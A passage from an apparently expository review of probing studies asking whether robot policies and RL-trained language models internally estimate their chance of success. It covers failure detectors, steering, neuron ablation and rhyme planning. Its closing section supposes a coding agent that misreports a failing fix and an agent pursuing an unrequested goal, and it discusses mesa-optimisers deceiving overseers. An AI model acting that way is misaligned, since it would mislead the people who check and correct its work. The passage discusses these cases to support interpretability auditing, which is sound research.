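| Share of the attempt elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

DINOv2, trained on images alone, and CLIP, trained on images with captions, both come within 0.04 of the best policies on unseen tasks, though neither was trained to control a robot. A random projection, which combines its inputs using random weights, already reaches 0.39. General-purpose image features add about 0.12, which leaves only about 0.04 for anything the policies gained from learning to act. This subtraction is rough because the models also differ in size and training data, but it suggests that any evaluation the policies themselves learned adds little to the score.

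The location of the signal also suggests that it reflects visible facts that tend to go with success, such as an object having moved from its starting place, rather than an estimate of value. On unseen tasks, the best features in Pi0.5 and OpenVLA came from the parts that process the image. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that changing the instruction leaves the features of Pi0.5's image encoder exactly the same, and a network can't estimate its chances of completing a task before it has processed the instruction. An earlier version of OpenVLA did almost as well, at 0.54, with features from a deep layer of its language model, so later layers can keep this information too.

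The low score for Pi0 is puzzling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network specialised for producing actions may discard information about outcomes. But Pi0's best features for unseen tasks also came from its vision encoder, which is far from the action output, and they did much worse than a random projection. Other researchers predicted Pi0's failures on unseen tasks fairly well from its final layer, as described below, so the network does hold some information about outcomes.

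The probes transferred badly on two other benchmarks. On CALVIN, an OpenVLA probe's R² fell from 0.30 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on unseen ones. On RobotWin, the best Pi0.5 probe's R² fell from 0.87 to −0.85, which is far worse than always guessing the average. The RobotWin probes had evidently learned cues for particular tasks instead of a general sign of success.

### Same task, same moment

To rule out the task and the elapsed time as shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues paired moments from the same task and time step whose labels differed by at least 0.2. The main Pi0.5 probe gave the higher score to the moment with the higher label in 94.2 per cent of 4,605 pairs. Across ten runs with different layers and random seeds, the average was 92.2 per cent. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50 per cent.

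The shuffling is a weaker control than it appears. The researchers randomly reassigned which member of each finished pair counted as better, and any probe scores about 50 per cent on that test. To find out whether a probe could succeed by memorising, they would have had to train new probes on shuffled labels. They also don't say whether the probe had trained on any of the attempts the pairs came from. If it had, 94 per cent overstates how well the probe generalises.

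Some pairs may also consist of two successes. If one attempt finishes after 90 steps and another after 150, their labels at step 80 are 0.91 and 0.50, so the probe can rank them correctly by recognising which robot is further ahead, and an image may be enough for that. Zhang and colleagues report this test only for Pi0.5. Running it on DINOv2 would show how much of the 94 per cent requires a policy.

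One test changed the instruction while keeping the image the same. A probe that measures the chance of completing the instructed task should usually give a lower score when the instruction no longer fits what the robot has been doing. The original instruction received the higher score in 54 per cent of pairs in the main run, and in 45 per cent with another random seed. The share also varied widely between tasks. It was 91 per cent for putting a wine bottle on a rack, but only 9 per cent for opening the top drawer. The features respond to the instruction, but not in the consistent direction that an evaluation requires. The test would be sharper if it used only successful attempts close to completion, where the original task is clearly more likely to be completed.

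### Choosing actions with a probe

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to help Pi0.5 choose its actions. At each decision, the policy proposed 16 chunks of actions. The simulator ran the first five actions of each chunk from the same starting state, and the probe scored the resulting scene. If any chunks completed the task, the program picked the one among them with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it put the simulator reward and probe score on a common scale and picked the chunk with the highest sum.

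| Task | Policy's default action | Random proposal | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, choosing proposals at random accounts for 7 points of the improvement. The other 10.7 points come from choosing them with a rule that had access to the probe's score, the simulator's reward, and whether a proposal had already succeeded. The same rule was not tested without the probe, so the probe's own contribution is unknown. On the drawer task, the guided choice made no clear difference.

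The procedure was also slow, averaging 482 seconds per attempt at pushing the plate, compared with 22 seconds for the default policy. The researchers then trained a less compute-intensive scorer to imitate the guided choices. In 50 attempts per method, choosing with this scorer rather than at random raised success from 70 to 86 per cent on the top drawer but lowered it from 50 to 46 per cent on the middle drawer.

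Even if the probe were responsible for the entire result, the experiment would show only that the information is useful to an outside program, not that Pi0.5 uses it. The probe also evaluates each scene after the simulator has carried out the actions. Leela's value head had the same advantage when it identified a winning sacrifice only after the move had been played.

### Five kinds of alarm

Other researchers have built detectors that use a policy's activations to warn of failure during an attempt. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the policy's final-layer activations from past successes and failures. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe trained only on successes. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) breaks OpenVLA's activations into simpler features before predicting the outcome. *Failure Prediction and Classification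 in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on what happens before a failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how unusual the activations are, without training on failures.

For the first two detectors in the table, the score is the chance that the detector ranks a failure above a success, so guessing would score 0.5. Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter measure that counts only alarms raised by the time of the failure. Random alarms would score about 0.2 on that measure.

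| Detector | What it predicts or measures | Policies and settings | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Whether the attempt will fail | OpenVLA, Pi0 and Pi0-FAST; two simulators and a real arm | 0.73–0.85 simulated, 0.64 real |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | How much of the task remains | Pi0.5; a simulator and a real arm | 0.90 simulated, 0.81 real (scored moment by moment) |
| Rogers and colleagues | Whether the attempt will fail | OpenVLA; a simulator | Not tested |
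| Podolinsky and colleagues | Whether a failure is coming, and what kind | Pi0.5 and GR00T-N1.7; simulators and a real arm | 0.39–0.48 simulated, 0.26 real |
| Seligmann and colleagues | How unusual the activations are, and whether successive plans agree | Pi0.5 and X-VLA; a simulator and a real arm | Not tested |

Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 and the smaller X-VLA also learn to act from demonstrations, without a value loss.

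A detector's performance on familiar tasks is often a poor guide to its performance on new ones. On the real arm, the SAFE detector scored 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unseen ones. Podolinsky's detector, on its real arm, scored 0.48 on familiar tasks and 0.26 on unseen ones, which is not far above chance.

*SAFE* offers an explanation for why some failures are easier to recognise. In simulation, Pi0-FAST usually failed in the same way. Its actions became unstable, and the arm moved into a strange position and out of the camera's view. Activations from failures at different tasks therefore looked alike. On the real arm, failures varied more, and successes and failures no longer formed clearly separate groups. The seemingly general failure signal in the simulator may largely reflect the arm's odd position.

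### Clocks and difficult tasks

A detector can also score well by measuring time. The LIBERO simulator stops when the robot succeeds, while failed attempts continue until a time limit. SAFE notes that a detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, it scores all attempts at a given task at the step where the shortest attempt ended.

The alarm used by Bhardwaj and colleagues includes the clock by design. Their probe estimates the share of the task that remains, which falls from 1 to 0 during a successful attempt. The alarm score is

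score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the current step and μ is the average length of a successful attempt. Suppose successes take 100 steps on average and the probe's estimate is stuck at 0.5. The score is 0 at step 50 but 1.0 at step 150, although the estimate has not changed. A slow attempt will eventually trigger the alarm whatever the activations contain. This makes sense for a practical monitor, but the researchers do not report how well the clock would do by itself, so the activations can't take full credit for the 0.90.

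They also fitted the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which Pi0.5 was built, before it had any training on robot actions. On successful attempts, the Pi0.5 probe predicted progress with an R² of 0.83, against 0.69 for PaliGemma. The scores for detecting failures were 0.93 for Pi0.5 and 0.88 for PaliGemma. Most of the signal was therefore present before the robot training, but that training improved it.

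Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning actions. But Pi0.5 had also trained on 5,000 attempts in the same simulator, so it may simply have become better at interpreting that simulator's images. Robometer, a model that learns to judge progress from robot videos, provides a partial check. After fine-tuning on 600 attempts from this simulator, its activations gave an R² of 0.76, higher than PaliGemma's but lower than Pi0.5's. Learning to act may well have helped, but this is uncertain because Robometer trained on far fewer attempts from the simulator than Pi0.5 did.

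Progress is also different from the chance of success. A robot carrying a slippery bowl may be 90% of the way through its task but about to drop the bowl.

Much of a detector's accuracy can also come from identifying which task the robot is attempting. Rogers and colleagues ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of ten LIBERO tasks. It put a book in a desk caddy in 80 per cent of attempts, but put two moka pots on a stove in only 12 per cent. The reported success rates imply that a predictor given only the task would score about 0.70 across the 500 attempts.

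Their detector scored 0.81 over all steps in the held-out attempts but only 0.68 over the first 80, so its early predictions may reflect little more than which tasks are hard. The researchers compared it with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome at each step, which does not test this possibility. Training the detector on some tasks and testing it on others would check whether it detects more than task difficulty.

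### Warnings before it is too late

The detector raises an alarm when its estimated probability of failure passes a threshold. The alarm is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues estimated when recovery became impossible by restoring saved simulator states and running the policy four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which none of these runs succeeded.

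| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Before the point of no return, the detector scored 0.71. This is again close to the score expected from knowing the task alone, although the two figures come from different sets of attempts.

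In the LIBERO simulator, SAFE flagged about 40 per cent of Pi0-FAST's failures after only the first step. Nothing had gone wrong yet, so the activations could carry information only about the instruction, the starting layout and the policy's response to them. These warnings could be real forecasts, but a detector that had only learned to recognise difficult tasks or layouts would produce them too.

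Bhardwaj's monitor gave its first warning, on average, 60 per cent of the way through the failed attempts it detected. With the false-alarm rate set to 5 per cent, it caught 19 per cent of failures by the halfway point and 64 per cent by the end.

Podolinsky and colleagues argue that many detectors learn to recognise failures that have already happened. If every moment of a failed attempt is labelled "failure", much of the training data shows a robot that has already dropped the object. They had a language model watch videos of the attempts and mark when each failure began, then trained their detector only on what came before. On LIBERO-X, a benchmark with 218 tasks, this gave better early detection than the other labelling methods they tried. On test tasks that required a whole skill absent from training, such as pushing buttons, their detector scored 0.39, compared with 0.30 for a version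 of the SAFE detector.

An early warning of failure can come from superficial cues. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57 to 17 per cent by blocking part of the robot's view. Within failed attempts, a probe distinguished the steps shortly before failure from other steps with a score of 0.97. The same probe scored only 0.69 when the camera shook, and it raised an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt when the view was normal. The researchers trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions, so they don't claim that it predicts new failures.

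### Three explanations for the signal

A probe or detector could predict success or failure because the scene reveals the outcome, because the situation is unfamiliar to the policy, or because the policy internally estimates its chance of success.

Much of the evidence fits the simplest explanation, which is that the visible scene reveals the outcome. Image encoders that were never trained to act predict success almost as well as the policies do. The features that Rogers and colleagues extracted from OpenVLA also mostly correspond to visible events. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was strongest, 29 failed. That feature usually became active when the gripper had stalled next to an object such as a moka pot. The attempts in which another feature was strongest nearly always succeeded, and that feature became active when the robot was carrying an object to a basket.

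Rogers and his co-authors call such features markers of success or failure rather than causes. All of them come from the first layer of OpenVLA's language model, averaged over the image tokens. By that point, the network has had little opportunity to combine the image with the instruction, let alone forecast how its later actions will turn out.

Unfamiliarity can predict failure too, because policies tend to do badly in situations unlike their training data. The detector built by Seligmann and colleagues relies partly on this. It runs the policy on its training data and records the average μ of the final-layer activations and the way they vary together, Σ. During a new attempt, it measures how far the activations f lie from that average:

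distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The formula gives more weight to differences in directions where the activations normally vary little. It uses no information about success or failure. A second part of the detector compares each new chunk of actions with the overlapping part of the previous chunk, since a failing policy often keeps changing its planned actions.

Seligmann and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and a useless one scores roughly the proportion of attempts that fail. On altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, the distance alone averaged 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for Pi0.5. Adding the comparison of plans raised these averages to 0.94 and 0.72. On six real tasks with Pi0.5, the combined detector ranged from 0.63 to 0.96. When the two parts were about equally accurate, the distance usually gave a warning earlier.

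Much of failure detection therefore doesn't require the policy to evaluate anything, but unfamiliarity can't explain all of the results. In the simulator that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, a monitor for unusual images scored 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.67 on unseen ones, while their progress probe stayed at about 0.90. The monitor presumably did worse on unseen tasks because every image from a new task is somewhat unusual.

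Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures in which both the activations and the actions look normal, as when a robot confidently stops too soon or ignores its instruction. These cases are valuable for research because, if a probe could identify such failures before any sign of them was visible in the scene, neither unfamiliarity nor the visible scene would be a good explanation for the probe's success.

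The remaining possibility is that the policy estimates its own chance of success, but none of the experiments provides clear evidence for this. Such an estimate would have to depend on the scene, the instruction and the policy's own abilities, so two policies with different skills should give different estimates for the same scene and instruction. Pi0.5's advantage over PaliGemma could come from such an estimate or from a better representation of how far the task has progressed.

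### Pushing activations towards success

Interventions could give stronger evidence than prediction, but few researchers have tried them. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a method that pushes a VLA's activations towards the region they occupy in successful attempts. When a steered robot succeeded, its activations stayed close to the average for normal successes throughout the attempt. When it failed, its activations moved only part of the way towards that average or drifted back to the pattern of normal failures.

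The paper presents this as confirmation that the regions are linked to how the robot performs the task. But some link is unavoidable, because a succeeding robot sees a scene that looks like success, and the scene affects its activations. The success region may also encode what a successful robot does, such as closing its gripper around a handle. Pushing activations into that region could then produce the right movement without changing any estimate of the robot's chances of success.

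Podolinsky and colleagues intervened on the robot instead of the policy's activations. In one simulated example, their detector paused the policy as it was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment. A correction program moved the gripper towards the correct one, and the policy then finished the task. They presented this and similar examples as demonstrations and did not measure how often the corrections help. As with Zhang's guided choices, an outside program acts on the signal, so the examples provide no evidence that the policy itself acts on it.

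### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would measure value more accurately. The result of one attempt is a noisy label, because a robot can succeed by luck from a bad position. Researchers could estimate the policy's real chance of success from each state by restoring that state in the simulator and running the policy many times. Rogers and colleagues did this with four runs per state, but one success in four is compatible with a true chance from about 5 to 70 per cent. Fifty runs would reduce the uncertainty to about 12 percentage points either way.

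The researchers would then change one thing at a time and observe how the probe's estimate of success responded.

| Change | If the probe reads the scene | If it detects unfamiliarity | If the policy evaluates its prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but harmless wallpaper | No change | Estimate falls | No change |
| A familiar object now blocks the target | Estimate falls | Little change | Estimate falls |
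| Same image, with a familiar instruction that the policy often fails | No change | Little change | Estimate falls |

Changing the instruction is the most informative of these tests. LIBERO-Goal suits it because its tasks share a scene. Zhang and colleagues found that Pi0.5 succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at putting the bowl on the stove but in only 27 per cent at pushing the plate. Given the same starting image, an estimate of the policy's chance of success should therefore be much higher with the bowl instruction. An image encoder such as DINOv2 can't produce this difference, because its features are the same for both instructions. The probe would have to be trained on other tasks, because otherwise it could memorise which instructions tend to go with failure.

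Deliberate changes matter because accuracy on ordinary attempts can be misleading. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) found that the error in predicted trajectories averaged 7 millimetres when both attempts from a given start succeeded and 55 millimetres when both failed, so more accurate predictions seemed to go with success. But one change of context reduced the average error from 39 to 31 millimetres while successes fell from 106 to 52 out of 128.

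The study also shows how hard it is to ensure that a change is harmless. Altering the robot's appearance lowered success on a drawer task by 7.8 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 5. In another task, the supposed background changes altered no pixels, so they tested nothing. Researchers would have to rerun the policy after each change to check that its real chance of success had stayed the same.

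If a signal passed these tests, researchers could edit it and watch what the robot does. Some demonstrations show a person missing an object and trying again, so a policy trained on them may have learned to retry when an attempt is going badly. Suppose the robot has just missed a cup. If its decision to retry depends on an estimate of its chance of success, artificially raising that estimate should make it continue to the shelf with an empty gripper. The edit would have to leave the network's representation of the gripper intact, because a robot that wrongly registered the cup as in its gripper would also continue to the shelf.

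## Language models trained without a critic

Robot policies trained by imitation encounter few failures during training, whereas language models trained by reinforcement learning encounter many, because they write their own answers and a program marks them right or wrong. Methods such as GRPO do this training without a critic, so researchers can use it to test whether a policy-only network forms a value estimate when training rewards success directly.

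### A group of answers in place of a critic

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Besides subtracting the average reward for a group of answers from each answer's reward, r, it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

*What Broke & Why* gives an example with four answers to a mathematics question, two of them right. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The table adds two other possible results.

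| Right answers out of four | Group average | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The state value at the start of an answer is the model's chance of getting the question right. A critic would predict this value, whereas GRPO estimates it by sampling a group of answers and averaging their rewards. In a group of four, a right answer counts three times as much when the other three are wrong as when two of them are right.

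The measurement is rough. If the model's true chance of answering a question correctly is 0.5, then on average one in eight groups of four answers will be all correct or all incorrect. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Larger groups give better estimates, but if the number of answers per training step is fixed, each step covers fewer questions.

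### Reading the chance of success

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tried to avoid this trade-off by reading the value from the model's own activations. They wanted to estimate the expected reward for a question, averaged over the answers the model might give. They sampled several answers to each question and trained a probe to use information about one answer to predict the average reward of the others.

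The probe is linear and takes three kinds of input. The first is the model's hidden states (the activations passed between layers), averaged over the last few tokens of the question. The second is the same average over the last few tokens of the model's reasoning. The third is token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

The researchers tested four models on five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. For each pair of model and dataset, they also trained a separate critic, starting from a copy of the model. They trained both predictors on the same 4,096 examples. The table shows how well each predictor's estimates correlated with the model's average score over eight answers to each new question.

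| Model | Mathematics: probe | Mathematics: critic | Coding: probe | Coding: critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 combinations. The two distilled models learned by imitating answers from DeepSeek's larger model R1, without a value loss. Choi and colleagues do not describe the original training of Qwen3-4B or GPT-OSS-120B. If the developers of those two models used a critic, it was probably a separate network, as is usual for language models.

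The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it sees both the question and an attempt to answer it, while the critic sees only the question. The researchers tested different probe inputs on Qwen3-4B, again using mathematics questions.

| Input to the probe | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.49 |
| Hidden states from the question | 0.57 |
| Token entropy | 0.78 |
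| Hidden states from the reasoning | 0.82 |
| Both sets of hidden states and entropy | 0.83 |

When given only the question's hidden states, the probe did worse than the critic had, so most of the probe's advantage seems to come from seeing the model's reasoning. The researchers also tried seven small neural networks in place of the linear probe, and none achieved a correlation above 0.83.

Token entropy, which can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without examining its hidden states, achieves most of the full probe's correlation. The choice of layer made little difference. The full probe's correlation was 0.81 with hidden states from layer 1 and 0.83 with those from layer 19. Choi and colleagues show that a model's internal signals predict its success rate well, but much of that prediction may come from the model's uncertainty about what to write next.

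### Using the probe in training

Choi and colleagues then used the probe in place of a critic, in a method called POISE. The model writes two answers to each question, and the baseline for each answer is the probe's prediction from the other. Suppose the probe predicts 0.6 from answer A, which is right and gets a reward of 1, and 0.5 from answer B, which is wrong and gets 0. A's advantage is then 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and B's is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

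The researchers swapped the readings because a baseline that depends on the answer it is used to evaluate can bias the learning. When the model wrote one answer per question and they used that answer's own reading, it averaged 40.7 per cent on seven sets of competition problems, compared with 50.1 per cent for the full method.

POISE needs only two answers per question, so a batch of 512 answers can cover 256 questions. With eight answers per question, it would cover 64. The researchers proved that, for a fixed baseline, a batch of B answers with m answers per question gives

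variance of the update = W/B + mD/B

W is the variation among answers to the same question, and D is the variation between questions. Reducing m shrinks the second term.

The table compares average scores on 17 benchmarks. RLOO uses the other answer's reward as the baseline, and DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Training method | Source of the baseline | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
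| No further training | None | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | One other answer | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | Average of eight answers | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO | Separate critic | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | Probe | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE did best with both models, but it beat PPO by less than one point, and confirming such a small difference would take repeated runs. The reduction in model size is clearer, since a linear regression replaces a critic as large as the policy.

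The probe learns from stored activations, so its errors never directly change the policy's weights, and the policy remains policy-only. As with the guided robot policies, an outside program uses the signal, so the gains don't show that the language model itself uses it when writing an answer.

### Difficulty, uncertainty and progress

A probe might predict success by recognising features that make a question hard for anyone. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on up to 60 models to predict how difficult people had found problems from American mathematics competitions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. Probes did about as well on models that had only been pretrained on text as on models with further training. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was 0.87 for both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions.

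A problem's difficulty for people is not a policy's value, because it stays the same whichever model answers. The probes did much worse, with correlations of at most 0.58, when the labels came from other language models' success rates on school mathematics problems. The problems also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the probe's difficulty direction. Pushing it towards "easy" improved its accuracy, shortened its answers and made it write more Python code. On one problem, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the steered model wrote code and found the right answer. The researchers report no comparison with random directions, and the steering may work by encouraging code or discouraging repetition, without changing any estimate of difficulty.

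A better test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so that predictions of correctness can't rely on the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states did little to improve predictions across questions once difficulty was taken into account. They still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so they contained some information about the particular attempt.

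This information can appear before the model states an answer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a probe that predicted whether the next intermediate answer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another model trained by imitation, would be right. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning approached that answer. By then, the model may already have worked out the answer, so the probe could be detecting a correct result that isn't written down yet.

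As with robots, a measure of progress can be mistaken for an estimate of success. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes predicted how far a model was through its reasoning, though less accurately when the reasoning was longer.

Researchers can measure value during an attempt by letting the model continue several times from the same point, as Rogers and colleagues did with a robot policy. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains one set of probes to predict the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and another to predict whether the final answer is correct.

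Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used the same procedure to measure how much each paragraph of reasoning changed the chance of success. They kept only paragraphs that changed it by more than 0.3. They then trained a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, to predict these changes.

The rank correlation was weak, averaging 0.28 across layers. But the researchers had rescaled each activation relative to its average over the whole answer, which removes any signal that stays constant, such as the difficulty of the question. The result is therefore modest evidence that the activations carry information about how the attempt is going. When a probe on the best layer chose among four continuations, three models averaged 72.3 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 66.1 per cent when the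 choice was random.

### Removing neurons that predict success

Xu and colleagues also searched for "value neurons", meaning single numbers in a layer's hidden state. They trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer would be right, then kept only the inputs with the largest weights. The predictions hardly got worse when they kept just 1 per cent of the inputs.

These neurons predicted success only moderately well before a model began its answer. Across four models and two benchmarks, the probe had an average chance of 0.67 of ranking a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Using only the length of the question gave 0.62. This comparison favours the neurons, because the researchers report the score for whichever number of neurons worked best. At the end of the answer, the probe's score was usually above 0.8.

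Ablation had a much larger effect. Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo normally solved 75.2 per cent of the mathematics problems. Setting 1 per cent of the neurons in one layer to zero changed that rate as follows:

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The neurons are evidently important, but it is less clear that this is because they represent value. A model that lost only its estimate of success should still solve some easy problems, so a score of 1.2 per cent suggests much broader damage. Removing the layer 2 neurons had little effect on two tests of factual recall, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward. But broader damage could also affect reasoning more than recall, because small errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning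 and factual questions usually need only a short answer.

The researchers call these results preliminary. They note that probes trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. A gentler intervention would give better evidence that the model uses the estimate if slightly lowering the predicted chance of success made the model check its work more often without making its writing less coherent.

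### Before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning creates a value estimate, the estimate should be missing or weaker before that training. Xu and colleagues compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with the SimpleRL-Zoo version. Their figures imply that the two models shared about 44 per cent of their top 1 per cent of value neurons, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was similar with a version trained by PPO.

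The base model had not yet undergone this reinforcement learning, so the training can't have produced its value neurons. However, further training often leaves much of a network's structure intact. If the probe tends to select neurons with large activations, the overlap could reflect that structure and have little to do with value.

Lugoloobi and Russell tracked the accuracy of their difficulty probes during a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model's own accuracy rose from 64.7 to 76.2 per cent at its peak. Probes for human difficulty stayed about as accurate or improved, while probes for other language models' difficulty became up to 50 per cent less accurate in the early and middle layers. Neither set of difficulty labels measured this model's own chance of success, which changed during the run, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO strengthened a value estimate. It also covered only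 one run of this model.

The most direct evidence that such a signal affects behaviour comes from *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026). They trained language models to move through mazes in which some tiles brought a reward and others a punishment, and marked the tiles with emoji that had no obvious good or bad associations. According to *functional-wellbeing*, davidafrica's replication of the study, the training method was a variant of GRPO, so it did not use a critic.

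Han and colleagues then extracted one direction from the activations on rewarded paths and another from those on punished paths. The two were nearly opposite. Steering with the punishment direction on unrelated tasks made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and repeatedly go back over their reasoning. Steering with the reward direction had the opposite effects. This direction also tended to be more active on correct answers than on incorrect ones, even among answers given with similar confidence.

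The researchers interpret this as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. A model that used such an estimate would probably go back over its answer when the estimate was low. But a direction that represents good and bad in general could produce many of the same effects, including the negative self-descriptions. The experiment doesn't show that the signal rises and falls in proportion to the chance of success, as a value estimate should.

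Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created the direction. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence for feelings in language models, points out that steering had the same effects on models that had never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues also found that most of the effects persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. People often describe success, failure and reactions to both in writing, so learning to predict human text may be enough to produce such a representation.

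### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models can also represent a word well before writing it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet, using a method like the one Lin and colleagues later applied to chess. Anthropic has not published enough about the model's training to establish whether it included a value loss.

Researchers gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added features for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though this broke the rhyme. The planned word therefore influenced the rest of the line as well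 as its ending.

Later experiments suggest that such planning depends on the model's size, though their results for small models conflict. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a later word early, from backward planning, in which that word shapes the text leading up to it. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, but within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families the effect was clear only in the largest model.

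Interventions show a similar pattern. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It also changed the words before the rhyme, but the new words did little to prepare for the new rhyme. Given those words without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested smaller open models and found no usable plan at the line break. Across 8,640 lines, edits there did not redirect the rhyme, but the same edits worked where the model wrote the rhyming word. These models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it, or they may store a plan in a form that the features do not capture.

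It is also unclear how common such planning is outside poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that a search of code and cooking texts found no similar features suitable for locating a plan. Rhymes form clear groups by sound, so they are unusually easy to detect.

Representing a planned word is a form of look-ahead, like the representation of a future move that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. It represents what the model is likely to write, but not how likely the result is to be good. The "rabbit" and "habit" features show that Haiku can represent two candidate words at once, but the experiment doesn't show whether it chooses between them by estimating which would make the better line.

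Researchers could look for an internal value estimate by comparing first lines that end in an easily rhymed word against lines that end in a word like "month", which has almost no rhymes. A probe at the line break might predict whether the couplet will succeed, even among examples where the model represents a planned word equally strongly. If changing the activations to lower that prediction made the model abandon a workable rhyme and look for another, that would be evidence that the model evaluates its plans as well as forming them.

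## Finding hidden evaluation and planning in trained agents

Auditors can observe an agent's actions, but its internal value estimates might also show what it is about to do and why. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug while its activations indicate that the fix will probably fail, its overseers could check the code before releasing it. It would be more worrying if an internal signal of success rose as the agent approached an outcome nobody had asked for, since this would suggest that it was pursuing a different goal.

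Dumas and colleagues looked for value estimates in Pong agents as a first step towards finding search. They suggest that proving a network does not search would also be useful, because such a network may generalise less widely and be less likely to deceive its overseers.

### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for this concern. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good network weights. A network produced by training is a mesa-optimiser if it is also an optimiser. The base objective is what training rewards, and the mesa-objective is what the network's own search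 uses to rank its options. Programmers do not specify the mesa-objective directly, so it may differ from the base objective.

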